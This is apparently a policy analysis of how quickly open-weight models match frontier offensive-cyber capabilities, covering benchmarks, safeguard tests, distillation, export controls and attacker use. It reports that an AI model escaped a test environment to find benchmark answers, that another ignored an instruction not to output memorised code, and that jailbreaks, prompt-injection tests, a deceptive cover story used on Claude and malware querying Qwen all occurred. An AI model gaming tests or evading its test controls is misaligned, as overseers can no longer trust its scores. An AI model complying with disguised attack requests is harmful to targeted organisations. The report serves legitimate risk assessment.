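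Without a limit on each attempt, one model might score higher only because it had longer to try. On ExploitBench, the limit was 300 messages per task. In CTF-Archive, it was a weighted total of one million tokens per hacking puzzle. A model would reach that total if it wrote 500,000 tokens and read a million different ones, with rereading bringing its total input to 13.5 million. The tokens it wrote would count as 500,000, the different tokens it read as 230,000, and its total input as 270,000.

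Whether a test limits time or tokens also affects the results. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, reports that with two hours per task, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks and Moonshot's Kimi K3 solved 36. But Z.ai assumed that GLM-5.3 writes 115 tokens a second and K3 only 40, so K3 could write at most 288,000 tokens in that time, against 828,000 for GLM-5.3. With six hours, K3 had about as many tokens as GLM-5.3 had in two, and it solved 70. About half the original difference therefore came from K3 being slower. K3's lower speed would matter to an attacker in a hurry, but not to one who can leave the model running for a day.

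**Some of the tests should be secret**, because a model may have trained on public ones. GLM-5.2 was six points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems. It was 36 points behind on PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another language that CAISI has never published. The two tests measure somewhat different skills, so training on public problems may not explain the whole difference.

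The two cyber tests in CAISI's main results, ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, are both public, so the cyber scores don't have the same protection. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, gives them some independent support. Irregular used its own tests and, like CAISI, put GLM-5.2 in a similar range to Opus 4.6, though it found GLM-5.2 less reliable. GLM-5.2 did well on short tasks but completed none of Irregular's multi-stage attacks.

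### Testing safeguards separately

A model that refuses every task and a model that can't do any of them will both score zero, so testers have to measure refusals separately from ability. The nonprofit SaferAI couldn't finish its cyber benchmark on Anthropic's Opus 4.7 because the model refused so consistently. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

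CAISI tested the closed models' abilities with their outer filters switched off, and tested their safeguards with the filters on, as they are for ordinary customers. It added no filters to GLM-5.2, since someone running a private copy wouldn't have any.

CAISI first tested GLM-5.2's safeguards with 30 openly malicious hacking requests. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. CAISI then asked it to develop exploits for ten ExploitBench tasks without stating a malicious purpose, and it never refused. An attacker could therefore avoid most refusals by leaving out the reason for the request.

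GLM-5.3's safeguards were weak as well. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. None of the techniques worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells Claude, but GLM-5.3 also refused none of Irregular's offensive tasks. Closed models from other companies have done worse than Claude did here. Researchers at Far.ai, a nonprofit, found hundreds of general-purpose jailbreaks for xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web, though xAI and Google can at least fix the weaknesses.

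Even a good result on these tests is only limited reassurance about an open-weight model, because people who download the weights can remove the model's refusals. CAISI tested only what a user could get through prompting, and treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

CAISI also tested whether attackers could hijack GLM-5.2 by hiding instructions in emails, calendar entries or documents that it reads while working for a user. None of the 31 publicly known attacks it tried succeeded. This result is mainly useful to organisations considering the model, because these attacks target the model's users.

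### How much the error bars cover

CAISI gives a standard error for each score. In CTF-Archive, GLM-5.2 solved 39.3% of the puzzles (standard error 2.9 points) and Opus 4.8 solved 48.4% (standard error 3.0). If the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(2.9² + 3.0²), or about 4.2 points. The true difference is probably between 1 and 17 points, so Opus 4.8 was very likely better, but the size of its lead is uncertain. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 was two points behind DeepSeek V4 Pro with a standard error of about seven, so the result doesn't show which is better.

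These errors cover only chance variation, and changes in the set-up can matter more. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in CAISI's test, with a standard error of 0.9 points. Two weeks later, it scored 24% in the joint test with AISI, nearly three standard errors higher. Small differences between reports therefore call for caution, even when each report's error bars are narrow.

### Kimi K3: results in a week

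Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 through its own website, apps and API, and promised in *Kimi K3* (2026) to release the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before the weights were due.

| Test | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Last Ones", average step reached out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
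| ExploitBench, score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| ExploitBench, flaws on which the model achieved arbitrary code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |

K3 completed all 32 steps of "The Last Ones", the simulated company network, in one of its ten runs. The two best publicly released closed models had done so in six and seven runs.

The week was enough to answer the most urgent question, whether anyone would soon be able to download a model as good at writing exploits as the leading American ones. K3 clearly wasn't as good, since the difference between 0 and 20 successes out of 41 is far too large to be chance. The tests also clearly showed that K3 was better than GLM-5.2, until then the strongest open-weight model for cyber, and that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks. The one complete run showed that K3 could take over a small, weakly defended network if somebody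 gave it access and told it to attack.

It was much less clear how often K3 could do that. One success in ten runs is compatible with a true success rate from below 1% to about 45%. K3 did not achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 flaws in ExploitBench, but if those were a random sample of similar flaws, it might still succeed on up to 9% of such flaws.

The choice of tests was a bigger limitation. Moonshot hadn't yet published the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI say the way K3 was hosted limited them to a selection of cyber tests. They placed K3 on their overall cyber scale using ExploitBench alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, gives a different impression. Z.ai later measured 80.0% for K3 and listed 83.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although CyberGym doesn't distinguish well between leading models.

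A hosted model can also differ from the weights the developer later publishes. SemiAnalysis dates the release of K3's weights to 27 July, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* states that a technical report came with them. After that, testers could check the July results on their own machines and run tests the institutes had left out.

Irregular did the second of these and reported the results in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Irregular ran K3 on its own installation, and K3 became the first open-weight model to complete one of the company's multi-stage attacks, which closed models had first done in early 2026. K3 produced no confirmed result in Irregular's hardest tests, in which a model must find new vulnerabilities in real software. Irregular thinks K3's main weakness was unreliability over long periods of work, more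 than a lack of basic security knowledge. This fits the July results well, since K3 got much further than GLM-5.2 on the long attack but rarely finished it.

The reassurance didn't last long, because 18 days after K3's weights came out, Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, which was about as good as Mythos Preview at producing complete exploits. Testers can't infer much about the next open-weight model from finding that one is well behind, so they have to start again with each major release.

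### Why a score can be too low

An untuned test like AISI's may understate what a model can do, because an attacker may spend months getting one model to work well, while an evaluator has to test several in a few weeks. On ExploitGym, for example, K3 solved nearly twice as many tasks when Z.ai tripled the time limit. Better tools, or a human expert who steps in when the model gets stuck, might improve results further.

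Testers also normally take the model as released, although anyone with the weights can train it further. Further training could matter more than the choice of tools. Z.ai turned GLM-5.2's base model into GLM-5.3 with extra training alone, and more than doubled its ExploitBench score in two months. So CAISI's July result was a fair measure of GLM-5.2 as people downloaded it, but a poor guide to what a skilled developer could make from the same base model. Most criminals have nothing like Z.ai's staff, data or computing power, but a government might.

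Trained refusals can also lower a model's score, and CAISI left them in place for every model. This probably had little effect on GLM-5.2's exploit results, since it refused none of the ten tasks CAISI checked. It would matter for an open-weight model that refuses more often, because a low score could reflect refusal training that an attacker would remove. Testers can at least count refused tasks separately from failed ones.

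### Why a score can be too high

Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on programs with planted flaws, and memorized code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular reviewed. A model that has memorized the original program can compare it with the altered one to find what changed. That doesn't help with a real vulnerability, where the flawed code is the original and there is often no clean version to memorize.

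Help Net Security reports that memory gave the model an early clue in some runs but only supported what it had already found in others, so the 80% doesn't mean that four out of five successes were false. Irregular has seen closed models use memory in the same way, which may inflate scores for both open and closed models without changing the lag much.

Cutting off internet access doesn't solve this, because the model has already memorized the code. Forbidding the model to use it doesn't work reliably either. In a separate test, Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to output remembered code, but it repeatedly output the code and reached the right answers. It is safer to test on private code, or code written after the model's training ended, and to read the records of successful runs.

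Models can also look up the answers. K3 escaped from a test environment in August and found a benchmark's answers online, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). Z.ai tried to prevent this in its cyber tests by letting GLM-5.3 reach only a short list of approved websites. For CyberGym, it also removed the programs' version histories, which might have contained the fixes.

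Even a genuine success may exaggerate what a model can do against a real target, because the simulated networks in these tests are usually easier to attack. Scores also depend on how often a model must succeed for an attack to count as completed. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks "at least once", which is a lower standard than completing them reliably. Qazinform's *Chinese AI model raises cybersecurity concerns in new tests* reports that leading closed models completed nine of ten scenarios in one assessment and 12 of 12 in another. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* identifies the model that completed nine as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and notes that its test wasn't identical to GLM-5.3's. The closed models were clearly ahead, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

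### Z.ai delays the weights of GLM-5.3

A developer can make testing easier by announcing a model some time before publishing its weights. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, told Baptista and Chen that, as far as he knew, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as the reason for such a delay before.

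Z.ai described three safeguards: systems that screen risky requests, systems that monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Only the training stays with a downloaded copy. Anthropic later found in tests that the training was easy to get around, so the two weeks don't seem to have produced strong protection.

How much a delay helps outside testers depends on what they get during it. AISI and CAISI needed a week for a preliminary assessment of K3, and CAISI needed about three weeks for its full assessment of GLM-5.2. Two weeks is therefore enough for an early warning but probably too short for a full set of tests. CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 on 17 September, about three weeks after the weights came out, and called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. If CAISI had received the weights on 14 August and taken as long as it did with GLM-5.2,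 it could have finished about a week after the public release.

A developer may also change the model during the delay, so testers with early access need to repeat some of their tests on the published weights. Irregular tested the official public version of GLM-5.3, which is the one attackers can download.

### Moonshot removes cyber training data from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce K3.1 Pro's underlying ability to find and exploit flaws. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that the company saw this ability improve steadily as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. For the open-weight release, Moonshot removed the security material and security tasks but kept the general coding tasks.

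The company measured the effect with an unpublished in-house test called xdev-bench-hard. The model receives the source code and compiled version of a program such as the Linux kernel, along with a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw in it. It must achieve arbitrary code execution with the program's normal protections switched on. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81.0%.

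Comparisons like this are useful and developers rarely publish them, but the percentages make the evidence look stronger than it is. Moonshot's five published scores on this test are 33.3%, 57.1%, 81.0%, 85.7% and 90.5%. These equal 7, 12, 17, 18 and 19 out of 21, so the test probably has only 21 tasks, or a small multiple of that. If it has 21, the model solved two fewer after the removal, which could easily be chance. The test may also understate the effect, since a model that solves nearly every task has little room to show extra skill.

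Either way, K3.1 Pro is still very good at writing exploits. The table below shows Moonshot's own results, as reported in IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, along with Z.ai's results for K3 on the first two tests.

| Model | ExploitBench (%) | ExploitGym (%) | xdev-bench-hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 32.2 | 8.1 | 33.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4 | 15.0 | 57.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | – | – | 85.7 |
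| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 74.7 | 20.7 | 81.0 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | – | – | 90.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0 | 34.5 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100 | 42.4 | – |

After the removal, K3.1 Pro still beat GLM-5.3 on all three tests and more than doubled K3's scores. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would advance the overall frontier of cyber ability, closed models included, which is a narrower aim than making the model safe. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. The ExploitBench figures fit this, since Z.ai lists 76.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out in July. But a developer could avoid advancing the overall frontier and still set a new record for open-weight models with every release.

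Maier points out that nobody outside Moonshot can check the comparison. Outsiders have neither the in-house test nor the version of the model trained without the removal. They also can't tell from the published scores how easily someone could put the missing skill back. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* notes that the licence lets people modify the model and train it further.

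To find out whether the removal lasts, an evaluator would need to retrain copies of both versions on the same security material, in a secure environment and with several fixed budgets. The evaluator would then test them on private tasks or on flaws disclosed after the training ended, using far more than 21 tasks and including some that neither version can solve at first. Because almost any model might improve with this training, the evaluator would compare the two versions to see whether the released one still trails afterwards and how much money it takes to close the gap.

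If a few hundred dollars is enough to restore the removed skill, the removal would delay only attackers who use the model without modifying it. If a gap remains even after an expensive effort, other developers would have a good reason to copy Moonshot. The company could give AISI or CAISI supervised access to the version that still has the skill instead of publishing it. Without that version, outsiders can measure how quickly the released model improves with training, but they can't tell how much of the improvement is skill that Moonshot had removed.

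## What sets the length of the lag, and what could shorten it

To match a leading model, a trailing developer needs computing power, effective methods and training data, and must then decide whether to publish the weights. A change in any of these can affect when people can download a model with a given capability, but some changes take effect sooner than others. A chip shortage, for example, mostly delays large new models and has less effect on further training of existing ones.

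### Money and chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Laboratories use most of their computing for experiments, so a company with fewer chips tests fewer ideas as well as training smaller models. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the lag has stayed roughly constant because this spending ratio has too.

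Developers using a tenth of the computing have trailed by months because the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls so quickly. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 with about 4 × 10^24 operations. OpenAI may have used ten times as many for o1, the first reasoning model, but that figure is speculative.

Chips also matter after training. A model with a larger token budget can score as if it were several months newer, so a government with spare chips could get better performance from an old open-weight model than it shows on a standard test.

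### Copied methods, staff and stolen weights

Methods spread quickly once people know that something works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, and several companies had reasoning models within months of o1. Cloutier and colleagues describe a cycle in which one laboratory makes an advance, the others work out how, and the gap closes until the next advance.

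Epoch AI doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold shortage of computing power. A company that understood a rival's new model on the day it came out would still need perhaps three months for a training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that they can't learn everything they need by copying.

Researchers take methods with them when they change jobs, but they move both to and from the leading laboratories, and the richest laboratories can usually pay more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for local prices.

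Stealing a leading model's weights would reduce the thief's lag to almost nothing, whatever the thief's research budget. It might not change the lag for publicly available models at all, since the thief would have good reasons to keep the weights private.

### Export controls and the delay to GLM-5.5

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so some Chinese developers rent them abroad. On 19 November 2026 a Commerce Department rule extended the controls to certain overseas data centres that provide large amounts of advanced computing to companies based in China. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that some operators already providing such computing need permission by 17 February 2027 to continue. Exporters now also need a licence to ship high-end AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil,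 unless the buyer is an American company or a subsidiary of one, according to Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips*.

The new rule may already be delaying releases. Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, and the rule could push it into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Both accounts come from anonymous sources, and Moonshot may not lose all of that computing, because officials will judge requests case by case.

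Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas Nvidia chips than some rivals, while Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use Chinese chips. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that he expects the gap to widen at first, but thinks the switch to domestic chips could later make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions.

Developers can also obtain banned chips despite export controls. *White House* (Stan, 2026) reports an official's claim that Moonshot built Kimi K3 with banned Nvidia chips, which Nvidia's chief executive disputed. If the official is right, an estimate based on legal sales would have understated the computing power available to the developer of one of China's strongest models.

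### GLM-5.3 improved without a new base model

Z.ai went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 in only 59 days. It kept the same base model, which has about 750 billion parameters, and trained it with much more reinforcement learning. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai used the same training method as for GLM-5.2, but with a larger and more varied set of simulated workspaces in which the model attempts tasks. Z.ai acknowledges in its model card, *GLM-5.3*, that the model's cyber skill grew faster than it expected.

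People who track computing power usually look for signs of a very large training run, such as a new data centre or a big purchase of chips. A tracker waiting for Z.ai to train a larger base model would have had no warning of GLM-5.3's jump in exploit skill, which came from extra training on the existing base model. This case shows that a developer can make a large gain in one skill with the chips and base model it already has. It doesn't show that chips are unimportant, because the extra training used more computing power and Z.ai hasn't published how much.

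In November, while GLM-5.5 was late, Z.ai also released an update built on an existing model, the 750-billion-parameter GLM-5.4. Export controls may therefore delay the next flagship without stopping the smaller updates between flagships, and those updates can include dangerous new skills.

Developers can also buy some of what they need for this training. Lambert writes in *GLM-5.3* that American data companies have been selling to Chinese laboratories, which may be buying many of the same practice environments as the American leaders. He is unsure how large this market is. He puts more weight on release speed, because Z.ai probably releases a finished model within days, while OpenAI and Anthropic often take months.

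### What American companies say about distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. The dispute is over Chinese developers that allegedly collect outputs from American models secretly and against the terms of service.

| Developer accused | When Anthropic made the accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
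|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | Summer 2026 | 28.8 million |
| Moonshot | September 2026 | Almost 300,000 |

The February figures come from Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), and the Alibaba figure comes from Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*. Alibaba's alleged campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used more than 25,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic accused Moonshot of passing questions from users of its Kimi chatbot to Claude through 5,380 fake accounts, presenting the answers as Kimi's own and later training on them, according to The Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses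 top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

A single request rarely reveals that someone is distilling a model, so Anthropic looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at the same skill and spread across hundreds of coordinated accounts. To identify who runs the accounts, it uses IP addresses, request metadata and sometimes information from other companies. In DeepSeek's case, the accounts also shared payment methods, and Anthropic says it traced them to particular researchers.

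Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic holds the account records. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, because it competes with these companies and supports export controls. Even proof that a company collected outputs wouldn't show how much they improved its model. The MiniMax case comes closest to showing this, because Anthropic was watching before MiniMax released the model it was training. When a new Claude model came out, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

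Moonshot denies that K3's gains came from distillation and credits changes to the model's architecture. China's commerce ministry has said that American accusations of this kind have no factual or legal basis. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about K3.

The dates give another reason for doubt about K3. *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reports the White House's claim that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable 5. But Fable 5 came out in June and was offline for more than half of that month, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, so Moonshot had less than a month of access before the launch. That is enough time to collect data for some late training, but Fable 5 is unlikely to be the source of most of K3's ability. Older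 Claude models could have contributed more.

### How much distillation helps

Epoch AI thinks distillation might let a company reach a given level with several times less computing power, which would close part of a tenfold gap, but the evidence is thin. In DeepSeek's own experiments, a smaller model with 32 billion parameters, trained on R1's outputs, scored 94% on a maths test, close to R1's 97%, but 62% on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where R1 scored 72%. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored only 34% on the science questions.

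The alleged campaigns varied widely in size. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 per exchange. At that rate, Alibaba would have collected about 220 billion tokens, Moonshot 26 billion in its first campaign, and DeepSeek 1.2 billion. People have distilled R1 with around 4 billion tokens, so the campaigns of Alibaba, MiniMax and Moonshot were big enough to matter, but DeepSeek's looks too small to explain much of its progress.

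Lambert doesn't think distillation is the main reason Chinese laboratories keep up, because a company can't copy practice environments, or the systems for running them at scale, from another model's answers. That is a good argument about GLM-5.3, but distillation and reinforcement learning overlap more than it suggests. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for use in reinforcement learning, and that distillers also collect tasks for their own models to practise on. One of The Business Times' sources said that better safeguards against distillation had contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. If so, Z.ai was relying on American models' outputs in some way.

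A crackdown on distillation would probably hurt independent labs more than those inside large technology companies. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that independent labs distill because they lack good data, whereas labs inside large companies can use data from the rest of the business. The article also noted that Anthropic hadn't caught any of the large companies distilling, but Anthropic has since accused Alibaba of the largest campaign of all.

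**Exploit-building may be harder to copy than general skill.** The Decoder suggests this as a possible reason why K3 was close to the American leaders on general benchmarks in July but far behind on exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a collection of Claude's answers would include plenty of programming but very few exploits. AISI and CAISI switched such filters off in their tests, which revealed skills that a developer training on the models' answers could hardly have reached.

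The explanation is plausible, but K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and filters against hacking can't explain that. Moonshot may have spent its effort elsewhere. Either way, the shortage of examples didn't protect anyone for long. GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview's rate of complete exploits a month after the joint test of K3. Exploit-building is well suited to reinforcement learning because a program can check whether an exploit works.

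### A worked forecast

A simple forecast takes the date when a capability first appeared at the frontier and adds the range of lags that testers have measured:

arrival = first frontier date + 4 to 7 months

AISI published this range in July, and most of the other cyber estimates fall inside it. Selected customers got Mythos Preview on 7 April, so the formula gives 7 August to 7 November. GLM-5.3's weights came out around 28 August, so the forecast would have been right for complete exploits. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May that China was 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). Counted from Mythos Preview's release, his range would have started in October, after GLM-5.3 came out.

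K3.1 Pro also fits the pattern. Moonshot released its weights on 5 November and reports that it scored 74.7% on ExploitBench. Anthropic's Mythos 5 had passed that score in June, about five months earlier.

No open-weight model has yet solved Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, in published tests. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first model to solve it. A lag of four to seven months from that release would put the first open-weight solution between January and April 2027.

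The forecast also depends on how success is defined. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones". K3 completed it once in ten runs, and its weights came out less than four months after Mythos Preview reached customers. But GLM-5.2 was nearly seven months behind on the average number of steps. The first open-weight success on Zero Energy could therefore come in January or slightly earlier, with reliable success some months later.

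If the frontier has jumped ahead of its trend, followers may need extra time to catch up. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve Zero Energy, so Astra was at least three to four months early by that standard. If followers keep their old pace and don't make a similar jump, adding four months to the usual lag gives May to August 2027. But followers sometimes do jump. Epoch AI put Mythos Preview seven months ahead of the trend, and adding those seven months would have led a forecaster to expect comparable open-weight exploits between March and June 2027, at least six months too late.

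Restrictions could also delay followers. OpenAI at first limited Astra's advanced cyber work to a small group of testers, so few outsiders could collect the outputs most useful for copying it. GLM-5.5's delay suggests that harder distillation and scarcer chips together set followers back at least two to four months, and Moonshot fears a delay of six months or more. Adding two to six months moves the forecast to between March and October 2027.

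| Assumption | Open-weight models solve Zero Energy |
|---|---|
| Usual lag | January–April 2027 |
| Followers don't match the jump | May–August 2027 |
| Chip and distillation limits slow followers | March–October 2027 |
| Both delays in full | July 2027–February 2028 |

The two delays probably overlap, so the bottom row is an extreme case. The delay is also likely to be shorter for hacking than for general ability, because filters were already keeping most exploit examples away from distillers and post-training can improve hacking skill without a new flagship model. Blocking distillation completely isn't realistic, because any legitimate customer can turn a model's answers into training data, as War on the Rocks points out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) also argues that Chinese developers keep the gains from each generation of American models they distil.

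A monitor should therefore keep January as the early end of the forecast and adjust only the late end for these delays. A theft, or a leading company's decision to publish its weights, could bring the date forward at any time, and past lags don't help predict when that might happen.

AI's growing role in AI research makes the lag harder to predict. Epoch AI expects it to help the leaders most, because they can run more copies of better models. But MiniMax says its M2.7 model helped with its own training, so followers will get some of the benefit too.

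### Foreign models that stay private

All of these lags compare published models. A foreign company or government could have a stronger one that outsiders never see. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, says in Axios's *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* that this is quite possible, and that Americans would be arrogant to assume they have the best models.

There is already one likely case, the version of K3.1 Pro that Moonshot trained without removing the security material. When a developer removes dangerous skills before release, the public model shows less of what the developer can do.

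The Chinese state may not need to build its own model to benefit. Remler (2026) explains in *Red Lines* that a 2017 law obliges every Chinese organisation to assist intelligence work, and that rules from 2023 give the authorities access to models' parameters and training data. The existence of these legal powers doesn't show that an agency has used them to obtain a particular model, and Remler acknowledges that practical obstacles slow military use of civilian technology.

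He also argues that governments should judge Chinese models by what they can do, because a model capable of running a cyber campaign is dangerous whether or not an American one is better. This advice is especially useful for private models, because a monitor can ask which attacks they would make possible even though it can't measure their lag.

A large hidden lead seems unlikely at present. A secret model would need chips, which Chinese companies are short of. Commercial developers also have strong reasons to show their best work. For example, Lambert says benchmark scores directly affect Z.ai's share price. If Z.ai releases its models within days of finishing them, it can't be holding back much for long. But a secret model that is only a few months ahead of the public ones, or is specialised for hacking, would be much harder to rule out. The argument that companies reveal their best work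 also gets weaker as more of them follow Alibaba in keeping their flagships closed.

### What outsiders can learn about them

Foreign models that companies sell as a paid service are only partly hidden, because testers can use them like any other customer, as AISI and CAISI did with K3 before its weights came out. Such tests can establish a model's minimum level of skill, but filters may hide further abilities, and the company may give its own staff, or a government, a better version.

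Chip supplies help limit how large a secret training run could be. Applications under the new American rule may also show officials which overseas data centres serve Chinese companies. Neither would reveal what those companies train. GLM-5.3 also suggests that a model's skill may jump without a large new purchase of computing power.

Research papers can show what people are working on, including in the armed forces. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* covers Chinese papers on using distillation for military purposes. A paper is good evidence that its authors understand a method, but much weaker evidence that anyone has deployed it. The most sensitive work may never be published.

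Procurement notices have similar limits. They can show which agency wants a system, what it should do and sometimes who won the contract, but a specification describes only what the buyer hopes to get. Secret purchases won't appear in public notices.

Company claims are most useful when other people can check them. When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, it opened a public ledger of 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 open-source projects, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* (2026). The projects' maintainers can confirm whether the flaws are real and serious. But the total doesn't show how much human experts helped, how many false alarms they discarded, or how many of the flaws the model could exploit. The same questions apply to the bug-finding tool from 360, a Chinese security company. It also matters which model that tool runs on, because a good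 tool built around a public model wouldn't be evidence that 360 has a secret one.

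## Watching for attackers who use open-weight models

Once the weights of a capable model are public, a monitor also needs to know whether attackers are using it. Since no provider keeps records of what people do with downloaded copies, investigators have to rely on evidence from victims' systems, decoys and files that attackers leave exposed. By late 2026 there was good evidence that attackers had used DeepSeek and Qwen models, but little evidence beyond forum talk and vendors' warnings that they had used GLM or Kimi models.

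### The espionage campaign that Anthropic caught

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service, which it described two months later in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). According to a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The operators told Claude they were a security firm testing clients' defences, and Claude then did 80 to 90% of the work by itself.

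A victim could have logged the attempts against its own network, but only Anthropic could see the attackers' cover story, the other targets and how much of the work Claude had done. The National CIO Review's *Claude at the Center of the First Documented AI-Driven Cyberattack* reports that Anthropic responded by banning the accounts, warning the affected organisations and building new classifiers to flag suspicious requests.

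Providers can also count cases. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. Nobody can produce a similar count for attackers running GLM-5.3 on their own machines.

The records sometimes reveal a lot about the people involved. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably living in Changsha, who used Claude to search for zero-days in security products. Two were undergraduates, and one was interviewing for a job in offensive hacking. In another case, a Russian espionage group had AI agents check whether security products detected its malware and rebuild it until it went undetected. Someone who examined an infected computer would have found only the finished version.

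Providers can still blame the wrong person. One hacktivist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that identify paying customers, so the requests appeared to come from the keys' owners. A provider also can't see what attackers do after they switch to somebody else's model.

### LAMEHUG, malware that called a Qwen model

On 10 July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, found phishing emails aimed at government officials. Each carried a program called LAMEHUG in a ZIP file disguised as a ministry document. According to The Hacker News (2025), LAMEHUG contained written descriptions of what the attackers wanted done. It sent these to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and ran the commands the model returned.

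The LAMEHUG malware's commands collected information about the computer and copied documents into a folder for theft. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, calls it the first known malware to query language models as part of an attack. Security Affairs' *LameHug* reports that CERT-UA linked the malware to the Russian hacking group APT28 with only moderate confidence.

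Investigators could name the model because LAMEHUG called it through Hugging Face's API. Although the model was open-weight, the attackers weren't running it themselves, so its host could in principle have logged or blocked the requests. If the attackers had run Qwen on a rented server, CERT-UA would still have found the written descriptions in the malware, but it might have had only a server address to identify the model by.

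A malware sample also doesn't show how many computers it infected, or whether the group used Qwen for anything else. If attackers use a model only to choose targets or write an exploit, the malware may contain no trace of the model.

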